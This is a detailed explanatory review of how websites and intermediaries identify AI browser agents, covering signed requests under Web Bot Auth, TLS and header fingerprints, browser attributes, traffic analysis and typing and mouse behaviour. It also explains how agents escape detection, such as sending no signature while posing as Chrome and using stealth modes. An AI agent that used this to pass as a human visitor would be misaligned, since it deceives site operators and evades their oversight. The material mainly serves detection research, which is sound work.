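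A dishonest customer of a signing service can get a valid signature without stealing a key. Lee's *The age of agents* names the first four agents that Cloudflare listed as signed, in August 2025: ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. All four act for many users. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore also signs browser traffic with its own service key, although Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. A person who rents a browser from a service like these to abuse a shop gets the same valid signature as the service's other users.

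Google's reCAPTCHA team, which runs a widely used service for keeping abusive bots off websites, raised this problem in an IETF presentation, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025). It explains that when an operator mixes many customers' traffic, abuse becomes much harder to control and a few bad users damage the operator's reputation. The team wanted to tell customers apart by pseudonym so that it could penalise one without penalising all, and said it did not need their real identities.

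A more basic problem for local agents is where to keep the key. If a company puts the same private key in every copy of its browser, a customer could extract it and sign anything in the company's name. Giving each copy its own key would avoid this, but sites could use the key to track one person across the web, which is why Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals. The company could instead keep the key on its own server and have each browser send requests there for signing, but this would add a delay and reveal to the company which sites its customers visit.

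Block designed Goose to run locally, but Lee writes that users of all four listed agents work through remote browsers. This suggests that Goose's signing happens there and not on users' own machines.

The largest gap in Web Bot Auth is that agents do not have to sign their requests. It can stop others from using OpenAI's name, but it cannot detect an agent that does not identify itself. Most web requests, including those from people's ordinary browsers, carry no signature, so a site that blocked all unsigned requests would also block its human visitors. A site can respond with an error that asks for a signature, but the agent can ignore it and try again while posing as Chrome. Meunier and Major state that a verifier can infer nothing about a client from a missing signature, "not that it is automated, not that it is human". The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*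 page, excludes methods for distinguishing bots that do not take part from other visitors.

### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI describes its own practice in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, and Google describes its own in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. For most other companies, the evidence comes from outside sources, including the bot-detection company Fingerprint, the adopter list in Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, and Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026).

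| Operator or software | Signing, as of autumn 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All requests from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | OpenAI |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent | Google |
| Amazon | Bedrock AgentCore's browser, by default | Lumar |
| Meta | A small number of requests from Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | Rijo |
| xAI | Little or none of Grok Bot's traffic | Fingerprint |
| Goose, Browserbase, Anchor Browser | Listed by Cloudflare as signed agents since August 2025 | Lee |
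| Perplexity | Unclear | |

OpenAI's commitment is the firmest in the table, but it applies to a browser agent. For its search crawler, OpenAI still documents a user-agent string and a list of IP addresses. The Amazon entry is less well supported than it looks, because Lumar's evidence for it is a third-party website.

Google published its signing instructions on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. It calls the scheme experimental and tells sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. It explains that the standard may still change and that sites have spent decades building systems and policies around the older checks. *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google was still signing only some Google-Agent requests at the end of October.

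Meta began signing requests without announcing it. Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, noticed signatures on requests from Meta's Muse assistant and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler starting around 12 October 2026. He described the number of signed requests as growing but still "relatively small", and gave no count. At the end of October, Meta's public documentation still described only an IP-based check for sites to use.

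*Web Bot Auth*, a page on the reference site specification.website, lists Perplexity and Anthropic among companies that publish signing keys, but it cites nothing from either company to support this. Castle tested Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025 and found no signature.

Whether an agent built on an open-source framework signs its requests depends on who runs it. Programmers have published free signing code in several languages, including Python and Rust, so a developer can add signatures to almost any agent. The developer still needs a domain, a directory of public keys and a safe place for the private key.

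Segura's observation comes closest to an independent measurement of adoption, but it covers only one company. There appears to be no public figure for the share of agent requests that carry a valid signature.

Verification is further along. OpenAI lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel as checking its signatures automatically, and DataDome and Fingerprint verify signatures too. But a valid signature does not guarantee entry. Sites on Vercel need no extra settings to admit OpenAI's cloud browser, while OpenAI tells site owners who use Akamai, Cloudflare or HUMAN Security to add a rule allowing it.

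### The state of the standard

Companies started using Web Bot Auth well before the IETF took charge of it. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025 and set April 2026 as the target for sending the main specification to its steering group, which approves standards. The working group missed that date and adopted its first draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's document history. That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it, and its details may change before it becomes a standard.

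Early adoption has left some incompatible formats in use. Willison's 2025 request used a plain text value for the Signature-Agent header, while the current draft requires a labelled entry. Verifiers may accept the old form but do not have to.

The charter covers search crawlers, web archives, AI training crawlers and agents that act for users. It excludes the identity of those users, the reputation of particular bots, and access to APIs. The April deadline also applied to a second specification, for publishing more information about a bot's operator. That work includes a proposed format for registries of agents, which Meunier and others have written up in a separate draft.

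### Reasons to sign and reasons not to

Signing protects operators from impersonation and frees them from maintaining a list of IP addresses. It can also improve access, since Cloudflare now counts signed agents among its verified bots. In a presentation, the reCAPTCHA team argues that everyone's incentives align, because users want to automate tasks, agent companies want those tasks to succeed, and sites want customers, including those who send an agent. The team says anti-abuse systems obstruct agents because they treat automation as a sign of abuse, so agents are "guilty by association" and need special treatment. A verified name would let those systems treat a well-behaved agent differently and report bad users to its operator.

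This argument is convincing for a shop that earns money from an agent's purchase, but much weaker for a site that earns money from advertising, because an agent can take the information without a person looking at the page. For such a site, a signature mainly makes the agent easier to block. Cloudflare gives every request from Browser Rendering, its own signed remote browser, a bot score of 1, the score for requests it is most certain are automated. A local agent that sends no signature may score as human and avoid the site's rules for bots.

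A small operator gains less from signing its requests than OpenAI does. Its signature proves that it controls a domain, but most site owners have never heard of that domain and have little reason to let the operator's agent in. Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator that cares only about access may do better by leaving its requests unsigned and claiming to be Chrome.

Some detection companies penalise agents that don't sign their requests. Fingerprint labels agents such as Muse and Grok Bot "bad" when they arrive without a signature, though it notes that the label does not mean they are malicious. It can apply the label only because it recognises these agents from other traces in the browser, so an agent that leaves no recognisable trace avoids the penalty.

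## Fingerprints of the connection and the browser

An agent that sends no signature and calls itself Chrome still has to open a connection, agree on encryption and load the page. Each step leaves traces of the agent's software and the machine it runs on. An intermediary receives these traces in a fixed order, starting with the visitor's IP address and ending with browser properties that a script on the page can read.

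### Address reputation

Reputation services identify the network behind an address and record whether abuse has come from it before. Fayolle and colleagues used one such service, which linked 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses to hosting companies and 14% to abuse. For BrowserUse's "stealth" mode, both figures were 98%. That mode connected directly from data centres instead of through the residential proxies that BrowserUse's ordinary cloud mode uses. The researchers could not tell whether BrowserUse intended this.

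The first packets also show roughly how far away the visitor is. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), an article by the designer of several widely used fingerprints, gives the formula

distance = one-way delay × speed of light in fibre ÷ route factor,

where light in fibre covers 0.128 miles per microsecond and the route factor, between 1.5 and 2, allows for indirect cables. In the article's example, a delay of 2,449 microseconds and a factor of 1.6 give about 196 miles, and the real distance was 194. If an address database places such a visitor on another continent, the database is wrong. A proxy defeats this check because it answers the first packets itself, so the delay gives only the distance to the proxy.

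Each packet also carries a counter that every router on the way reduces by one. Windows starts the counter at 128, while Macs, Linux machines and phones start it at 64. A packet that arrives with a count of 50 therefore probably did not come from Windows.

### The TLS handshake

The next trace is the Client Hello, the unencrypted message that opens the TLS handshake. In 2017 researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced JA3, which turns this message into a short code by hashing the client's encryption methods (cipher suites), extensions and other options in the order the client lists them. The same input always gives the same code, but any change to the input gives a completely different one.

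JA3 stopped working for Chrome in early 2023, when Google made the browser shuffle the order of its TLS extensions. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* (Bocharov and Martinetti) explains that Google did this partly to keep servers from depending on a fixed order. Sixteen extensions can appear in about 21 trillion orders, so the same copy of Chrome now has a new JA3 code on almost every connection.

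The security company FoxIO released a successor, JA4, in September 2023. JA4 sorts the cipher suites and extensions before hashing them, as Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* describes, so shuffling no longer changes the result. Bocharov and Martinetti give the string `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862` for the version of Chrome on Linux that was current in 2024. It breaks down as follows:

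| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | TLS over TCP, the older transport protocol (q would mean QUIC, a newer one) |
| 13 | TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The client names the domain it wants |
| 15 | Number of cipher suites |
| 16 | Number of extensions |
| h2 | The client prefers HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | Hash of the sorted cipher suites |
| 02713d6af862 | Hash of the sorted extensions and the signature algorithms |

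An analyst can match some parts of a JA4 string and ignore the rest. GreyNoise used this to track a scanner that kept changing its single cipher suite. Each change produced a new JA3 code but altered only the middle section of the JA4 string.

A JA4 string identifies the code that handles encryption, and many programs share that code. Most programs written in Go, for example, look alike. One program can also produce several strings. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, a copy of Chrome operated by hand produced three, depending on whether it used TCP or QUIC and whether it was resuming an earlier session. When OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and the local version of BrowserUse controlled Chrome, they produced no strings outside those three, so JA4 could not distinguish them from a person.

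Cloud agents had more distinctive handshakes. The researchers scored each trait by multiplying how common it was in one tool by how rare it was elsewhere:

V = P(value | tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools)).

V is 1 when a value appears in every visit by one tool and in no visit by any other. The most common JA4 string of BrowserUse's cloud browsers had a V of 0.89, and the researchers marked it as unique to BrowserUse. However, Cloudflare had recorded the same string, shown in the table above, as ordinary Chrome. The string was distinctive among the dozen tools in the experiment, but a website that blocked it would also have blocked people using an older version of Chrome.

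Fingerprints also go out of date. Some Cloudflare customers blocked an unfamiliar JA3 code, then discovered it belonged to a new browser release. In 2024, Cloudflare was analysing more than 15 million distinct JA4 strings a day, and it began giving customers statistics about each one, such as the share of its requests in the past hour whose user-agent string named a browser. This helps customers judge an unfamiliar fingerprint, but bots that pose as browsers also raise the share. Bocharov and Martinetti acknowledge that fingerprints "can be easily spoofed", and an agent that runs a real copy of Chrome produces Chrome's fingerprint without spoofing.

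### HTTP/2 settings and request headers

The remaining traces are inside the encrypted connection, so a CDN can read them but an internet provider cannot. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded these traces for six agents: AutoGen (Microsoft's open-source framework), BrowserUse, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern.

An HTTP/2 client begins by sending its settings, such as how much data it will accept before the server must pause. All six agents then raised that limit by 15,663,105 bytes and listed the four basic fields of a request in the same order, as expected if they all ran browsers built on Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome. These details could not distinguish the six agents from one another, though they can expose a program that copies Chrome's handshake but has its own HTTP/2 code.

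The agents did differ in one HTTP/2 value, the weight from 1 to 256 that a client can give each request to tell the server how important it is. The third request on a connection usually had a weight of 256 for AutoGen, Claude and Gemini, 220 for BrowserUse and ChatGPT, and 110 for Skyvern. The researchers attribute the differences to different builds or configurations of the browser. But Chrome sets the weight according to what a request is for, so the differences may only reflect which file the browser requested third.

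The headers are more revealing because several of them describe the same facts and can contradict each other. Chrome sends its name and version in both the user-agent string and a newer header, Sec-CH-UA. AutoGen's user-agent string most often named Microsoft Edge, but 99% of its requests had "HeadlessChrome" in Sec-CH-UA. Chrome uses that name when it runs without a visible window, as it often does on servers.

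Browsers also send headers beginning with "Sec-Fetch" that describe how a request started, what it is for, how it relates to the current page and whether a user's action triggered it. Some combinations of values are contradictory. For example, a request for an image embedded in a page cannot truthfully carry the value that means no page triggered it. Kang and colleagues found contradictory combinations in all of BrowserUse's requests and 41% of ChatGPT's, but in none from the other four agents.

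Some of their rules would also flag human visitors. One treats any page navigation without a user action as impossible, but real browsers send such requests when a script redirects the visitor. Another treats Skyvern's Sec-GPC header as revealing the agent's identity, but privacy-focused browsers such as Brave send that header for all their users to request that sites not sell or share their data.

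Another of their findings is probably a measurement error. Nearly every page request from all six agents was recorded with its headers in a new order, and the researchers suggest that the agents rearrange them to suit the task. But the browser assembles the headers without any input from the model. The software that logged the requests is a more likely cause, since all six products showed the same oddity.

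### Browser attributes read by a script

Once the page loads, a script can read properties such as the number of processor cores, and can check permissions such as whether the site may use the camera. Standard automation tools can usually be identified this way, because browsers set the property `navigator.webdriver` to true when such a tool controls them. Fayolle and colleagues found that this property alone was enough to detect Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer.

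Agents differed in less obvious ways. The table shows the most common values for several agents, including Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler that uses a language model. The researchers ran Crawl4AI on their own laptops.

| Visitor | Screen size | Processor cores | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (cloud) | 1280 × 960 | 13 | Most permission queries fail |
| Skyvern (cloud) | 1920 × 1080 | 32 | The only tool that used Microsoft Edge |
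| BrowserUse (cloud) | 1512 × 982 | 10, with a range of 2 to 64 | Most permissions denied |
| Crawl4AI (local) | 1080 × 600 | 8 | Most permission queries fail |
| Claude for Chrome (local) | 1920 × 1080 | 8 | Shares cookies with the human user |
| Humans | 2560 × 1440 | 8 | |

Cloud agents stood out because their providers run them on standard virtual machines. No other tool had ChatGPT Agent's screen size, and few home computers report 13 cores. These traits are easy to check, but they are also easy for a provider to change. Local agents report the core count of whatever computer they run on, which was eight for the researchers' laptops.

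### Contradictions between layers

Software can easily change one trait, but the others must then match it. Crawl4AI ran Chromium 145 on Linux. Its user-agent string most often declared Chrome 135 on Windows, while a separate interface that scripts can read still gave the real version. A server could also have checked the time-to-live counter in its packets, which starts on Linux at half the Windows value. Crawl4AI's stealth mode made the mismatch worse by declaring versions as old as Chrome 95. This mode also falsely reported arriving from links on outside websites and gave the notification permission as "default", which is not a valid answer to that query.

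ChatGPT Agent had a mismatch at a lower layer, in the TLS handshake. It declared Chrome 141 on a Mac, but its Client Hello offered 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions, while Chrome over TCP offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions in the same tests. One of the agent's 12 extensions otherwise appeared only in the handshakes of simple tools such as cURL. Another program, perhaps a proxy, probably opens the connection for the browser. OpenAI does not hide this agent, since it signs its requests, but an unsigned agent with the same design would be just as easy to notice.

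BrowserUse's cloud browsers may have had a similar problem. They identified themselves as Chrome 144 but sent the handshake that Cloudflare had recorded for Chrome in 2024. The researchers' copy of Chrome 144 never sent that handshake, because Chrome had since replaced one of the extensions in it. Either the cloud browsers were running an older version or something else was opening their connections.

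The key exchange method a browser offers can also indicate its age. Chrome 131, released in November 2024, replaced the experimental method Kyber768 with a standardised successor. Kang and colleagues found Kyber768 in 36% of the HTTP/2 connections from both AutoGen and BrowserUse. A visitor that claims to use a 2026 version of Chrome but still offers Kyber768 is probably running something else.

People can produce contradictions too. When an employer's proxy decrypts staff traffic, an employee's Chrome headers reach the site over a connection opened with the proxy's own Client Hello. A local agent in an ordinary copy of Chrome may produce no contradictions, because everything the browser reports about itself is true.

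### How well the layers separate agents

Fayolle and colleagues tested how much each layer contributes. In January and February 2026 they collected 1,383 usable visits from people, six agents, three automation tools and three simple scrapers. They excluded the scrapers' 13 visits because scrapers run no scripts. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the remaining visits and used it to classify the other 20% as coming from a person, an agent or an automation tool. The figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

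| Traits available to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.596 | 0.540 |
| TLS (JA4) | 0.454 | 0.415 |
| Address and TLS | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Browser attributes | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| All layers | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Address and TLS together identified every cloud agent correctly but confused local agents with one another, because the local agents ran on the same laptops, used the same connections and mostly controlled the same browser. An intermediary that relies on these two layers could identify ChatGPT Agent but would have little evidence to identify Claude for Chrome.

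Browser attributes separated the local agents. At that layer, the classifier still confused only BrowserUse's ordinary cloud mode and its stealth mode, which had nearly identical browsers. The two modes had very different addresses, which probably explains most of the improvement to 0.993 when the classifier had all the layers.

The result for humans has much weaker support. The researchers made all 40 visits in the human baseline themselves, on two Linux laptops with Chrome and Firefox. Each test therefore included only about eight human visits out of 274, and a classifier that mislabelled all eight could still have been 97% accurate. The baseline also included no Windows computers, Macs or phones, so the experiment cannot show how often the method would mistake ordinary visitors for agents.

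Using the same laptops for people and local agents kept the classifier from telling them apart by their hardware, but it may not have removed every accidental difference. The most commonly reported screen resolution was 2560 × 1440 for people's visits and 1920 × 1080 for OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and the local BrowserUse. The researchers may have browsed with a larger monitor attached. A classifier that learned this difference would do well in the experiment but mistake people with ordinary laptop screens for agents.

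The test was also closed-world, and visits by the same tool from the same few machines appeared in both the training and test data. The 0.993 score therefore shows that the six agents' browsers could be told apart in early 2026. This is still useful because two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in the researchers' separate tests.

### Recognition after a few requests

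Kang and colleagues had each of their six agents visit the same seven test pages 30 times. They also recorded 30 human participants and 30 sessions from each of three traditional crawlers. Their classifier used TLS, HTTP headers, the timing of requests, and typing and mouse movements. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the classifier identified visitors with 100% accuracy when it had all of this data.

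The June version reported results for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy, June version |
|---|---|
| TLS and HTTP/2 | 74.7% |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% |
| Typing, mouse and other page events | 87.6% |
| Timing of requests | 100% |
| All combined | 97.1% |

Surprisingly, timing alone did better than all the evidence combined. The researchers warn that an agent's pace depends on the task, the network and the model version. Every run used the same task and instructions, so the classifier may have learned how long each agent takes on those seven pages, and the timings would differ on another site.

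These figures also come from classifying whole visits, but a CDN that wants to keep agents away from a page has to decide at the first request. After three requests, the combined evidence gave a macro F1 score (the average across classes) of just over 60%. Timing was almost useless at that stage because measuring a visitor's pace takes many requests. The researchers suggest putting an unimportant page in front of the valuable content to gain time. This would work for a site with a natural entrance, such as a login page, but not for a news article that people reach directly from a search engine.

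The human baseline had more people than that of Fayolle and colleagues but even fewer computers. All 30 participants used the same laptop, which the researchers supplied to avoid recording participants' own addresses. The recordings of typing and mouse movements vary from person to person, but the TLS and header results for humans describe only that laptop. No choice of classifier or features can make those results represent the computers of ordinary visitors.

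### Traits of the product and traits of the laboratory

Kang and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were nearly indistinguishable at the network layers. The classifier in the June version never identified Gemini correctly from TLS evidence alone. Both agents sent "HeadlessChrome" in every request and left out Accept-Language, the header that gives the user's preferred language. The researchers suggest that the two share a back-end system.

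A simpler explanation is that both models controlled the same kind of browser in the researchers' laboratory. The June version names the developer versions of Claude's and Gemini's computer-use tools. With these tools, the model returns an instruction such as "click here", and the developer's program carries it out in a browser the developer supplies. The name "HeadlessChrome" and the missing language header would then come from that browser, whichever company made the model.

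The November version supports this explanation. It describes the agents as running in a default Chromium-based browser and attributes the order of the cipher suites to the host machine. In that version, ChatGPT shares both traits with Claude and Gemini, whereas in June 92% of its requests included Accept-Language and only 8% contained "HeadlessChrome". When Fayolle and colleagues tested the consumer products, Claude for Chrome sent the user-agent string of ordinary Chrome, and ChatGPT Agent sent OpenAI's signature headers. The shared traits therefore almost certainly come from the setup, and a website that looked for them would miss the Claude extension that people install.

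Comparing the two studies also corrects two claims in the June version, which describes Skyvern's handshake as uniquely identifiable by a 17th extension and a different final hash. Fayolle and colleagues recorded the same hash for Skyvern and identified the extra extension as the one a browser sends when it resumes an earlier session. Any similar copy of Chrome that reconnects over TCP should produce the same string.

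The other claim is that 39% of ChatGPT's HTTP/2 connections came from Firefox, because their JA4 strings began with `t13d2812h2`. The researchers took the 28 to be the number of extensions, but in JA4 `2812` means 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions. When Fayolle and colleagues ran Firefox over TCP, it sent 17 of each. ChatGPT Agent was the only tool in their tests that sent 28 and 12, and it did so on every connection they recorded. The string therefore probably comes from OpenAI's own connection software, which would make it more useful for recognising the agent than a switch to Firefox would be.

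### What an observer without the keys can infer

An internet provider can compute a visitor's JA4 string, but a local agent usually has the same string as the user's browser. To detect the agent, the provider would then have to rely on the timing and volume of the encrypted packets.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested how much traffic fingerprints reveal. Their method, AgentPrint, observes traffic between a user and an agent service, not between the agent and the websites it visits. The user's internet provider or employer could use it, but a shop's CDN could not, because the CDN does not carry traffic between the user and the agent service.

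AgentPrint divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and gives the counts to a neural network. Different activities produce different patterns. A web search causes one burst of traffic during retrieval and another during the summary. Image generation begins with a short text description, then a pause and a large burst. Traffic from a plain text conversation is much more even.

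The researchers trained the network on 50 agents, mostly specialised assistants for jobs such as searching the scientific literature or drawing diagrams. In a closed-world test, it identified individual agents with a macro F1 score of 0.866. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents that the network had not been trained on. The network scored higher, at 0.924, when identifying which of five kinds of activity was under way.

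Everyday use would probably be harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's main function, because they had found that casual questions produce generic traffic. Someone who asks an email-writing assistant about a headache, for example, gets a plain text answer that looks much like any other chatbot's.

An observer can also learn about a user from the mix of agents they use over time. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and tried to infer each user's group. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% if the groups were equally common. Accuracy fell to 58.9% when the simulation covered all 923 occupations in the dataset. It was 69.1% for 49 real participants, based on which agents they preferred to use. An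 agent service could hide these patterns by adding dummy packets or sending data in batches, but this would mean more traffic or longer delays.

A local agent gives its user's internet provider more evidence, because the provider carries both the agent's traffic to the company that runs the model and its traffic to the website. The provider could look for a repeated sequence in which data goes to the model, a reply comes back and a request to the website follows. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach. The website's CDN would normally see only the last step.

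## Identifying agents by how they type, scroll and click

A local agent in an ordinary copy of Chrome may send nothing unusual in its connection or headers, but it still has to use the page. To buy the running shoes, it has to choose a size, fill in an address and click a button. The software that carries out these steps for the model leaves different traces from those a person leaves. An intermediary can record these traces with a script and use them as a behavioural fingerprint.

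### From events to a classification

Browsers turn each action on a page into an event. Pressing a key produces a "keydown" event and releasing it a "keyup". Moving the pointer produces a stream of "mousemove" events, and other events mark clicks, scrolling, pasting and changes to a form field. A script on the page can register a listener, a function that the browser runs whenever a certain event occurs. The listener records the type of event, the time, and usually the position or the part of the page involved.

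The script then sends its records to a server. The script Kang and colleagues wrote for their test pages recorded the pointer's position at most once every 16 milliseconds. It held the records in memory until the visitor left the page or 5,000 events had accumulated, though a live defence has to report sooner. They chose this delay because more frequent reports would have mixed with the agent's own requests.

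The server reduces the events to features, which are numbers that describe the whole visit. Typing features include the average pause between keys and the average time a key stays down. Scrolling features include the distance and duration of each burst, and pointer features include how sharply the path curves. Many visits lack some kinds of event, and their absence can be informative. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), an agent that never presses a key gets −1 for every key-timing feature, which a classifier can use like any other value.

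Wang and colleagues used XGBoost, a classifier that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One tree might first test whether the visitor pasted anything, and then whether a typical key press lasted more than 50 milliseconds. XGBoost adds up the trees' outputs to score each class, such as "human" or "Skyvern", and picks the class with the highest score.

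Unlike traffic analysis, this method requires a script to run in the visitor's browser. A CDN can add the script to a site's pages, but an internet provider cannot. A program that doesn't run scripts produces no events, and neither does a person who reads a short page without touching anything. The evidence also arrives after the visitor has received the page, so it can help a shop protect its checkout but cannot stop an agent from reading a news article.

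### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a test website and gave every visitor a private copy at a random address, so they knew which visitor produced each event. Visitors booked a flight through a multi-step form, searched a shop for cheap keyboards and put three in the basket, or read a forum thread and posted a summary. The researchers ran seven agents 1,000 times each: ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Skyvern, BrowserUse, Meta's cloud agent Manus, and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. They also recruited 56 undergraduates, who did each task three times on their own computers and supplied 546 recordings.

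The classifiers were trained on 80% of the visits and tested on the rest. They labeled each visit as one of the seven agents or as "human".

| Features available | Number of features | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser attributes | 418 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 50 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 468 | 1.0 |

The behaviour score corresponds to about one mistake in 1,500 test visits. Browser attributes did worse because three of the local agents, Atlas, BrowserUse and Claude for Chrome, had the same browser fingerprint on the researchers' MacBook. Atlas had produced that fingerprint most often in training, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas.

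Typing separated the agents well:

| Visitor | How text enters a field | Pause between keys | Time a key stays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Typed | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Typed, except that only the last 20 characters of a longer text are | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| BrowserUse | Typed | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled in at once; typed when told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
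| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | | 67 ms |
| Comet | Pasted by software | | 3 ms (Windows only) |
| Atlas | Pasted by software | | |

People paused more than ten times as long between keys as any agent did, and their timing varied far more. They also often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one. ChatGPT Agent was also recognizable because it pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

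Pointer movement distinguished agents from people just as clearly. Before each click, the agents produced a single mousemove event at the exact spot they were about to click, while people produced a continuous, curved trail. Agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus tended to go straight to the element they wanted, which suggests that they had located it in the page's code. Others, such as Claude for Chrome, moved down the page in short bursts, as an agent would if it needed a new screenshot after each one.

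The most important feature in the combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted anything, but this is less safe to rely on than some other traits because many people paste too. The students' recordings are also a narrow basis for estimating how often ordinary visitors would look like agents.

### Unfamiliar tasks and early verdicts

The near-perfect scores come from a closed-world test in which the agents repeated tasks that the classifier had already seen. Wang and colleagues also trained on two tasks and tested on the third:

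| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour alone | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Behaviour alone did much worse because the tasks call for different actions. The flight form has many short fields and menus, while the forum has one long text box. A real intermediary serves millions of sites with layouts that its classifier has never seen, so 0.63 to 0.80 is a better guide than 0.9994 to how well behavioural classification would work there. However, these scores cover all eight classes, and a classifier can score badly by confusing one agent with another while still separating agents from people. Wang and colleagues do not break the scores down, so it is unknown how often the classifier made the more serious error of confusing agents with people.

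The combined scores are probably too high for local agents. Wang and colleagues changed the task but kept the same computers. They found that a local agent's browser attributes mostly reflect the machine it runs on, so the classifier could recognise their laptops on the unfamiliar task. It could not do that with a customer's computer, and the researchers did not test agents on machines missing from the training data.

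The study measured how quickly the classifier could identify agents by giving it only the first 5 seconds of activity, then 10, and so on up to 180. The score levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of feature, but took about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time most agents had finished their task. A site that wants to stop an agent before the agent pays would therefore have to act on weaker evidence.

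### How stable the traits are

In the November version of the study by Kang and colleagues, a classifier also separated six agents and 30 people with 100% accuracy using page events alone, up from 87.6% in the June version. Over the same period, accuracy from the timing of requests fell from 100% to 85.7%. Page events thus replaced request timing as the most accurate kind of evidence within five months, although the laboratory and the kind of test pages stayed the same.

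Part of the new result may come from the design of the test. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last of the seven pages in all 30 runs, while the human participants were told to complete every page. One of the classifier's features records which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could have separated people from these four of the six agents without using any data on typing or mouse movement.

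Both studies may have seen the pointer jump between clicks, although their findings on mouse movement appear to conflict. Wang and colleagues saw no movement between clicks. Kang and colleagues recorded more than 150 pixels of it for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on pages with a text field beside a button, and describe it as actual movement from one click to the next. Their measure, path length, is the sum of the distances between recorded pointer positions, so it is the same whether the pointer jumps 150 pixels from the field to the button or slides there.

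The disagreement about typing is harder to explain. Kang and colleagues counted 40 to 70 key presses per session for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, but Wang and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome filled in fields at once and ChatGPT Agent pasted text. Wang and colleagues also saw Skyvern type, while Kang and colleagues recorded no key presses from it.

The most likely reason is that the teams tested different software under the same names. Kang and colleagues used the developer version of Claude, while Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's extension for customers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested browser agents on online surveys in February 2026, and its results fit this explanation. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and Claude's entered text without any keyboard events, as the consumer products did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

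Even within one product, a trait can depend on the user's instructions. The forum task told every agent to type its reply instead of pasting it. Only Claude for Chrome switched to key presses in response, and its usual typing fingerprint disappeared. A trait can also depend on the computer. BrowserUse's source code sets a pause of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the test pages recorded pauses of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. Wang and colleagues suspect that the browser was busy drawing the page and processed the key presses in batches.

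These fingerprints are therefore specific to a particular release of a product, used in a particular way. Wang and colleagues saw little change in most of the commercial agents during their measurements, although ChatGPT Agent's browser attributes changed. Neither they nor Kang and colleagues tested a classifier on later versions of the agents it was trained on. An intermediary would have to collect new examples whenever a vendor updates its agent, and it may not know when that happens.

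### Detection with two features

If the traits come from the software that operates the browser, a detector may need very few of them. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation library. The tasks included logging in, filling in forms and reading Wikipedia. For comparison, they used a public collection of mouse recordings from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. They also generated 5,000 artificial bot sessions by drawing each feature from a chosen statistical distribution.

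They first trained four detectors to separate humans from bots, using no data from AI agents, and then tested them on the agent sessions. A simple neural network misclassified 39.1% of the agents as human, a more complex one 34.5%, a random forest 30.0%, and XGBoost none. When the researchers added agents as a third class in training, the three types of model they tried detected every agent in all 30 runs.

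The experiment by Choudhary and colleagues does not support their conclusion that a detector with only two labels is structurally unable to handle agents. XGBoost handled agents with two labels, and the others failed on a kind of visitor missing from their training data. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-label detector trained with agents marked as bots would classify them as bots. In practice, an older bot detector may miss agents until someone retrains it.

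The researchers then searched for the smallest useful set of features by testing all 9,401 combinations of up to five of their 17 measures of behaviour. They also tried removing features one at a time. Two features, mousemove events per second and the variation in click duration, were enough to catch every agent without mislabelling any human or bot as one. Playwright produces few or no mousemove events, and its clicks all last about the same time. Separating humans from bots as well took five features, which gave a macro F1 score of 0.991.

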